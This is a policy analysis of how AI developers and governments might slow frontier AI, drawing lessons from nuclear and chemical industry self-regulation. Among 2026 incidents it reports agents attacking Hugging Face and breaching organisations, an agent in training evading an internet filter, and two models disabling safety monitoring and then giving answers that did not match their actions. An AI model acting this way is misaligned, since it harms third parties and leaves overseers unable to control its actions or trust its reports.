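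The final estimates covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase would cancel more than three years of progress. The method assumes that learning to reduce pollution at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper for a company to do so at another, which is questionable for a programme that was supposed to spread good practice.

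The same economists' main estimate was that membership reduced accidents by about three a year per 100 plants, or 69%, although another method put the reduction at only 0.66 per 100. One possible reason for the better result is that an accident can kill workers and destroy a plant, so a company has its own reasons to take advice on preventing one. It has less to gain from reducing emissions that are already legal.

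In response to early critics, the chemical association replaced the codes with a new management system and required outside checks. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the association's announcement of a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Outside certification became compulsory for the wider programme in 2005.

Certification had little measurable effect on emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared emissions at 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible change on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.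 Both studies might have missed small improvements, but probably not a large one.

Outside auditors may not be able to fix a weak norm by themselves. An auditor may confirm that a company has a proper system for managing pollution even though its pollution isn't falling. AI developers could likewise pass an audit of their safety procedures without making their models any safer.

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still runs the programme. The council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, but it gives no figures for non-members, whose emissions may have fallen as well. Responsible Care has also spread to other countries, often in a weaker form. According to *Voluntary Codes*, many national associations did not require their members to take part.

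### What a norm needs behind it

Both industries had a shared reputation to protect, so a shared reputation is not enough to make companies follow industry norms. King and Lenox point out that pollution hurts a chemical company mainly by damaging the industry's image, which a trade association can improve with publicity instead of cleaner plants. Nuclear utilities would have found it much harder to repair their image with publicity after a second meltdown.

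Making performance public is also not enough if it is hard to compare. Anyone could look up a chemical plant's emissions, but King and Lenox had to do a lot of statistical work to compare plants fairly. INPO reduced a long inspection to one grade and showed it to the people whose opinion mattered most to a chief executive. Like INPO, an AI body might keep detailed findings private and show other developers a simple rating, though the public would probably want more than that.

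The two industries differed most clearly in what happened to badly run companies. A utility could face higher insurance costs, pressure on its managers and, eventually, an order from the NRC, while a chemical company risked little more than embarrassment unless it also broke the law. The chemical industry's association could not easily have imposed heavy penalties, because antitrust law often restricts how competitors can punish each other.

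The nuclear industry also had the advantages of fewer companies and regulation that limited competition between them. The two industries differed in so many ways that the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, evaluate compliance impartially, and have a way to revise their rules.

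Frontier AI has few leading developers, just as nuclear power has few operators, but AI developers compete directly for customers. A utility in Michigan gained nothing when one in Pennsylvania had an accident, whereas an AI developer might win customers from a rival that had one. That weakens the hostage argument unless an accident is bad enough to lead to regulation of all developers. An industry body such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be in a much stronger position if a regulator or insurers were prepared to act on its findings.

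### Protecting incumbents and delaying laws

Critics have accused the chemical industry of using Responsible Care to avoid regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite the researcher Michael Givel, who used previously confidential industry documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to avoid regulation. Even Nick Basta, who defended it in the trade press, allowed that it might have begun as a way to head off many new rules. Congress still imposed strict new limits on toxic air pollution in 1990, but it did not substantially revise the main chemical safety law, passed in 1976, until 2016. Responsible Care may have contributed to the delay, though the industry's ordinary lobbying could also explain it.

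Companies can also lose interest in outside scrutiny once the pressure fades. The Online Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*, by a seven-year member of the chemical association's Public Advisory Panel, concludes that self-regulation can benefit the public but falls far short of what the public needs. The association abolished the panel in 2000 and its successor in 2006.

Established companies may write standards that suit themselves. INPO developed its methods for large conventional reactors, and Aalo's adviser questioned how well they would fit small ones. If insurers require INPO's approval, a new company with a safe but unusual design could struggle to get insured. INPO has invited newcomers to join an advisory committee, which may help, though its board has traditionally consisted of executives from companies that own nuclear plants. AI start-ups would have similar reason to worry about safety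 tests designed by the largest developers.

The best argument for industry bodies is that they have expertise governments lack. INPO can borrow experienced operators from its members, and NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho that INPO's reviews are far more intrusive than the NRC's. The NRC has delegated some of its authority over training programmes to INPO. An AI regulator would struggle to write sensible tests if it refused developers' help.

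A government can draw on an industry's expertise while keeping its own powers. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered recommending a version of INPO for offshore drilling. Claims Journal (2010) reported that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation. The commission later warned that the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobbying group, was too compromised to run such a body. The institute still created a safety centre within its own organisation.

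The NRC may now be relying too heavily on INPO. It is cutting back oversight at the direction of the White House, and Nieh has justified plans for fewer inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. INPO built much of that culture while utilities knew that a serious lapse could bring in the NRC. If the NRC becomes less able to find problems itself, a utility that disagrees with INPO will have less reason to comply.

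## What AI developers have agreed among themselves, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI has no counterpart to INPO yet, though three developers are planning one. In September 2026, the heads of several leading companies publicly agreed that development should slow down. But each company has so far decided for itself when to pause and resume, and in the autumn Google kept releasing models while Anthropic held back.

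### Early promises, and one withdrawn

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. No leading developer paused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down in 2023 made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

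In July 2023, seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, protect them from theft and share information about risks. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it below those thresholds. Signatories included the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company that ignored them. Supporters of such promises hoped that lawmakers would later turn common practice into a legal minimum.

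Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if a model's dangers outgrew its safeguards. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. That developer corresponds to the one that complies alone in the ten-developer example, losing 10 and gaining 4. The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for a company in a close race.

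Four months later, Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company thought a pause would hold only if all the leading laboratories took part and could prove they had slowed. In effect, this makes developer consensus a condition of pausing. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not believe the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

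### What the July statement asks for

"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' statement of 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to slow down now. Fortune (2026) described the aim as the ability to slow development if necessary.

A copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. OpenAI also backed the statement as a company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it.

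The signatories disagree about what should follow, as comments quoted by The Decoder show. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, would prefer companies to design them voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Only 70 people left comments on the first day, so the views of most signatories are unknown. The statement is good evidence that many people in the industry want the means to slow down, but much weaker evidence that they would agree on when to use them.

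### Pauses after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work that summer after accidents of their own. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026).

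Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work on its models again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company ended that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead connected the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new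 model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

The August pause ended when OpenAI restarted the delayed run. It is less clear when the September pause ended. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. In October, two of its models wrongly switched off safety alerts and monitoring while helping to repair the company's own systems, then gave answers that did not match what they had done, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese report. Some use of models with tools had therefore either continued or resumed by then.

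No rival had to agree to any of these pauses. Each company stopped after something had gone wrong in its own systems, when another accident could have driven away customers or brought in regulators. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a developer would stop because of a danger found at another company. Amodei called for that kind of response when he urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

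### Amodei's three steps

Amodei gave two reasons in September for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and this could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on safety.

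His plan begins with embedded evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether a developer kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. But if the evaluators found a breach, somebody would still need the power to act on it.

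The second step is for developers in democratic countries to agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The third is for those governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states, above all China. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought the easiest of these agreements would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement.

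Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other developers. Sam Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's call to slow down, but press reports at the time mention no matching promise from either. Musk expected research to continue and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model would reduce misuse by customers, but the developer could still use it to build the next one.

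Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by late November. Six companies, including Google, Meta and SpaceX, accepted audits and third-party evaluations under a voluntary White House accord (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). However, occasional audits give evaluators much less than continuing access does.

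The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It also objects to METR, the research group Amodei named as an example. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the article traces part of its funding to a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. None of this proves that either evaluator would hide a problem, but a firm that earns $200 million a year from a client has a reason to keep that client happy, and rivals may doubt its reports. A common body could deal with this by collecting fees from all developers and assigning the evaluators itself.

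### Anthropic slows down and Google carries on

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, when a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted better security and a better-behaved model. It moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

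According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic has also adopted a rule that a new model that advances the frontier may not work on future models for 14 days, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. The aim is to let people study a model before it helps build another.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China, and possibly half of a lead over an American rival. Meanwhile, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker.

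The delay shows that a leading developer will sometimes delay without a promise from its rivals, despite Anthropic's reasoning in February. The company had listed its shares 11 days earlier, so investors could have punished it. But six weeks is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk, and there is no sign that Google delayed anything in response. Amodei does not expect voluntary action to be enough and, according to UA.News, wrote that only legislation could secure widespread compliance.

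Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day by suggesting flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. Limiting capability could produce quite different rules from limiting speed, since a company that improved its models slowly might never violate Amodei's waiting period but could eventually exceed Altman and Brockman's limits.

### Those who disagree

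Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the warnings irresponsible and said that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to the companies that would slow down, so he has an obvious financial interest. But he is right that nobody has measured the probability of such a disaster, and a reader who thinks it negligible has little reason to accept slower development.

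Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the whole industry did not need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His argument is reasonable if a model mainly endangers its developer and that developer's customers, but weaker if it endangers everyone.

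Zuckerberg and Huang also worry that regulation would burden new developers and let established companies capture the regulator, according to 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条"终局之路*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who is writing them. Cohere later signed the French-led declaration of November, as did Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, but Google and Meta have not. Signatories agree to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

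The cartel charge is somewhat plausible, because an equal slowdown would keep the leading developer ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and argued that society should not trust him with the decision. A wish to protect its lead explains Anthropic's delay in November less well, since Anthropic gave up time while a close competitor carried on.

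Others think the companies are offering too little. David Robinson, who had recently left a senior safety role at OpenAI, said in the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law" and that developers now produce new generations of models within weeks of each other. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to Amodei's November essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

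The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticised the strategy behind Anthropic's voluntary measures. Amodei hopes that a successful and careful company will push its rivals to copy its safety practices. But by competing for the lead, Anthropic also pushes them to develop more powerful models. Thezvi thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate.

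### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body to set common rules. The idea came from Hassabis, who proposed in July that an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, test the most powerful models before release. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, based on unnamed sources, reported in September that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight.

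*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body that would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. 龙 adds that it would support the evaluators working inside each developer. According to Stan, the three companies had first wanted a federal agency to supervise the authority, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

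The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel violators. Under federal law, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join, so expulsion usually closes a firm's brokerage business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

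The planned Authority would have voluntary membership and no government supervisor, and its founders have not set out any enforcement powers. A developer that disliked a ruling could leave and continue selling its models. This would make the Authority more like Responsible Care than FINRA or INPO. Even if all three founders obeyed it, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developers would remain outside.

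The founders also disagree about whether the Authority should test models itself. Doing so would give it its own evidence, so it would not have to rely on auditors that developers had chosen. But it would need expensive computers and skilled staff, many of whom would have to come from the companies they were judging. The US government's testing centre may lack the money and technical capacity to test the most advanced models instead, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bangladeshi news report. The same report names two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, as possible chief executives.

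The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Public reporting showed no launch by 4 December 2026.

### Competition law

Developers that agree to slow down together might break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States. OpenAI makes no agreement if it delays a model on its own because it considers the model unsafe, but if OpenAI and Google agree that both will delay, a court might see two competitors restricting supply. Courts condemn some agreements of that kind without considering their benefits. The penalties can include prison for executives, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

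A safety motive may not protect an agreement among developers from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court answered that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial, and that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress.

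Authorities have also challenged agreements about the pace of technical progress. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the major American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A court could be more sympathetic to AI developers, because they would be holding back a technology they thought dangerous rather than one that protected the public, but no court appears to have ruled on such an agreement.

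Common safety standards are less risky, because judges usually weigh a standard's benefits against its effect on competition. Developers could probably agree on how to test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and each could then decide how to respond to the result. An agreement not to train larger models before June would be much harder to defend. Standards can still cause trouble if incumbents use them against newcomers. In 1988, the Supreme Court upheld a plastic electrical conduit maker's victory over a steel producer that had packed a standards meeting to have plastic excluded.

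This helps to explain an apparent disagreement between Amodei and Altman. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support, and *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express interprets his second step as requiring an antitrust waiver. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, because a company can admit evaluators or stop its own training at any time, while a joint limit on the speed of development is more likely to need legal protection.

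The Standards Authority may therefore lose some of that protection if it goes ahead without federal oversight. In 1975, the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commission rates did not violate antitrust law, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. A private AI body with no supervisor could not make the same argument. The Justice Department could tell the companies that it did not intend to sue, but customers and foreign authorities could still sue.

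Congress could grant an antitrust exemption for an agreement to limit AI development, or impose the limit itself. Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, each company would be obeying a law, so the companies wouldn't need an agreement. They may lobby together for such a law, because the courts have protected joint petitions to government since 1961. An international limit that countries wrote into their own laws would also avoid most of the antitrust problem. So even if every developer agreed to slow down, they would probably still need their home governments' consent to do it without antitrust risk.

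### Altman's three options

In mid-October, Altman described three possible futures for the industry to OpenAI's employees. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported the meeting, and Huxiu attributes the account to two unnamed people who knew what he had said. OpenAI has not published his remarks as company policy.

Altman favoured an international agency modelled on the IAEA, as he had in 2023. Another option was to merge the main laboratories, or combine their work, in an organisation like CERN. He called this the "Demis plan", after an idea that Hassabis had about ten years ago. Competition authorities would have to allow such a merger.

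In Sam Altman's remaining option, one company would achieve recursive self-improvement first and use the resulting wealth to deprive all its competitors of computing power. Altman described this as "melt everyone else's GPUs" (their AI chips), according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). He said the option was obviously bad and that he included it only for completeness. It is the only one of the options that would not need other developers' consent. According to 龙, some employees took it as a criticism of Anthropic.

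Altman reportedly said that OpenAI needed to decide within a year which option to promote. The first two options would require large-scale coordination between companies or governments, and in the meantime OpenAI could not let its competitors gain on it. A company can consistently support a limit on everyone while refusing to follow it alone. But if Google and Anthropic reasoned the same way, all three companies could want an agency and still race until someone else created one.

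OpenAI has since begun work on limits for systems that continuously improve themselves, under the internal name "pacing 2.0", according to Jagran Josh's *Why Sam Altman Rejects GPU Monopoly for Safe AI Development*. Anthropic plans to produce a separate policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, Huxiu reports.

### What each developer has endorsed and done

California law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they can rewrite the framework. The White House accord is voluntary, although its signatories have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of the developers below is legally required to slow down if its rivals or an industry body ask it to.

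| Developer | What it has endorsed | What it has done | What binds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators, a legal speed limit, the Standards Authority and the November declaration | Dropped its 2023 pledge to pause; paused some training in the summer; admitted evaluators; delayed its next model by at least six weeks | Its own policies, which it can change; its contracts with evaluators; the voluntary accord |
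| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators, an international agency, the Standards Authority and the November declaration | Paused training in August and September; shelved a release | Its own policies and public promises; the voluntary accord |
| Google | The Standards Authority; Hassabis supported the call to slow down | Released four Gemini 4 models in the autumn | Its own policies; the voluntary accord |
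| Meta | Its chief scientist signed the July statement, but Zuckerberg doubts that the industry needs to slow down | Delayed one model over safety and security concerns | Its own policies; the voluntary accord |
| SpaceX | Musk supported the call to slow down, but expected research to continue | No publicly reported pause | Its own policies; the voluntary accord |
| Cohere | The November declaration; Gomez opposes rules written by the largest developers | No publicly reported pause | Its own policies; the declaration is voluntary |
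| Z.ai | The Seoul commitments of 2024 | No publicly reported pause | Chinese law; the Seoul commitments are voluntary |

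## What the United States and China can require of their developers

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off two of its newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government ordered it to stop foreigners from using them. The government did not need other developers to agree, and Anthropic had little choice. The US can therefore compel a leading developer to act, but it has mostly chosen not to use this power for AI safety. China has broader powers over its companies and has shown no more interest than the US in slowing them down.

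### The June shutdown

Export controls restrict the goods and technology that people in one country may supply to foreigners. The June order applied them to the use of finished AI models. Because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, everyone lost access for 18 days. Companies have good reason to obey such orders, since wilfully breaking American export controls can lead to 20 years in prison.

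In written answers to the Dutch parliament on 31 August, state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed that Dutch and other European users had abruptly lost access because of an American decision in which Europe had no say and no right of appeal. The Dutch government had received no warning. The restrictions had ended by the time of the reply.

Aerdts expected little harm to Dutch businesses, partly because they could use other good models. But Europe had no model of its own as capable as Fable or Mythos. Most of the alternatives presumably came from other American companies, so an order covering those companies too would have done much more harm. Anthropic had shared Mythos with selected organisations in critical sectors, which used it to find flaws in their software before attackers did. Aerdts thought other models could find many of the same flaws, but that organisations without the best models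 might eventually fall behind.

The June order dealt with who could use the two models, and there is no sign that it stopped Anthropic from working on their successors. A ban on use is easy to check, because customers notice at once when a service stops. To enforce a pause in training, officials would need to know what was happening inside the company's data centres.

If developers start verifying their customers' nationality, Washington will be able to cut off one country without cutting off Americans. That would make the power easier to use and leave allies more exposed to it.

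### What Washington leaves to the companies

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the order asked developers to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, but they could decline. An earlier version had allowed for 90 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico, which described the change as the industry's latest victory in its campaign against heavier federal oversight.

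A national security memorandum followed on 6 June. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, considered the two directives more cautious than the administration's earlier approach, which had left companies relatively free to act as they chose. But on the day of the shutdown, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported that the administration still relied on voluntary cooperation and focused its policy on cybersecurity and national security rather than on AI safety more broadly.

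On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX announced a one-page accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

Nautilus, a science magazine, collected some of the criticism. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, said the accord let companies define safety for themselves and set no consequences for a breach. Luiza Jarovsky, who studies AI governance, noted that it left "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the industry, pointed out that it did not mention pacing, which Amodei had called for and Altman had endorsed about two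 weeks earlier.

Mark Zuckerberg defended the accord. He said the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The companies could start work without waiting for Congress, and the accord leaves open the possibility of making its commitments law.

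The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the companies met members of the administration's AI task force. Channel NewsAsia reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By the same date, the companies will announce how they plan to introduce controls, including some to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

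The companies will coordinate this work through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). They therefore choose the auditors and write the internal standards, while the government helps set the dates. A company that misses a date breaks no law. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to sue a company that misled customers about its safeguards, as it has sued companies over privacy promises, but the suit would punish the company for the deception rather than for the unsafe model.

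In July, the administration was reviewing a stronger plan for an industry-funded standards body under government supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes Google's proposed version, in which developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. That requirement would have amounted to a licensing system. The executive order stalled, and three companies went ahead with the unsupervised Standards Authority instead. Public reporting showed no supervised body by 4 December.

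### Bills that would let the government stop a model

US export controls can keep a model from foreigners, but no federal law specifically lets an agency halt a model because it is unsafe. Several proposals would give an agency that power.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Main condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | The federal government | The model is unsafe | Senators were negotiating in September |
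| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Department | A serious incident involving an expensive, commercially successful system | In a House committee in late November |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department, through a federal judge | A near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Shared privately with members of Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The system is superintelligent, dangerous or unauthorised | In committee |

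The Senate draft centres on a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking such steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws.

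Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the terms of the House bill, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day, roughly 15 times the daily earnings of a system that brings in $500 million a year.

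The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that attack. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents used an unreleased model in an internal test.

Under Anthropic's draft, a judge could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that no other federal agency could suspend the model. Those conditions would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but they would be hard to meet if the danger was serious and the evidence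 still uncertain.

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar is much stricter. It would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily halt work on some advanced models and require government permission to develop others. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide) reports that some people responsible for violations could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill also calls for international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence. It comes closest to the domestic law that an international limit on training would need.

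Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if everyone votes. A law to halt models will therefore need Republican support. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain.

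### China's powers over its developers

Chinese developers already need the government's approval to offer many AI products to the public. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. More than 300 services had registered by the end of 2024. Under technical guidance from 2024, developers should keep at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of the answers in a sample are acceptable.

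Much of this testing is for political content, but it shows that a government can make developers test their models before release. The 2023 rules exempt models that developers do not offer to the public in China. The present system mainly controls what reaches users, so a training limit would need a new rule.

Beijing can also act without a law written for AI. In November 2020, regulators blocked the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin. The following year, they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. The Communist Party has committees inside large private companies, and state-backed funds hold small stakes with special rights in some of their subsidiaries. An AI company that defied a direct order from the national leadership would take an enormous risk.

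Enforcing a rule throughout China would be harder. Illegal CFC production in eastern China continued for years after a national ban. Local governments have invested heavily in data centres and AI companies, so some officials might be reluctant to report a violation by a local business.

Beijing says it wants AI to be safe and under human control, but it also wants AI to be adopted quickly. A government plan from August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. After Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported that Xi had called for more communication and coordination on AI risks, but it did not mention a limit on development.

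### Chip controls

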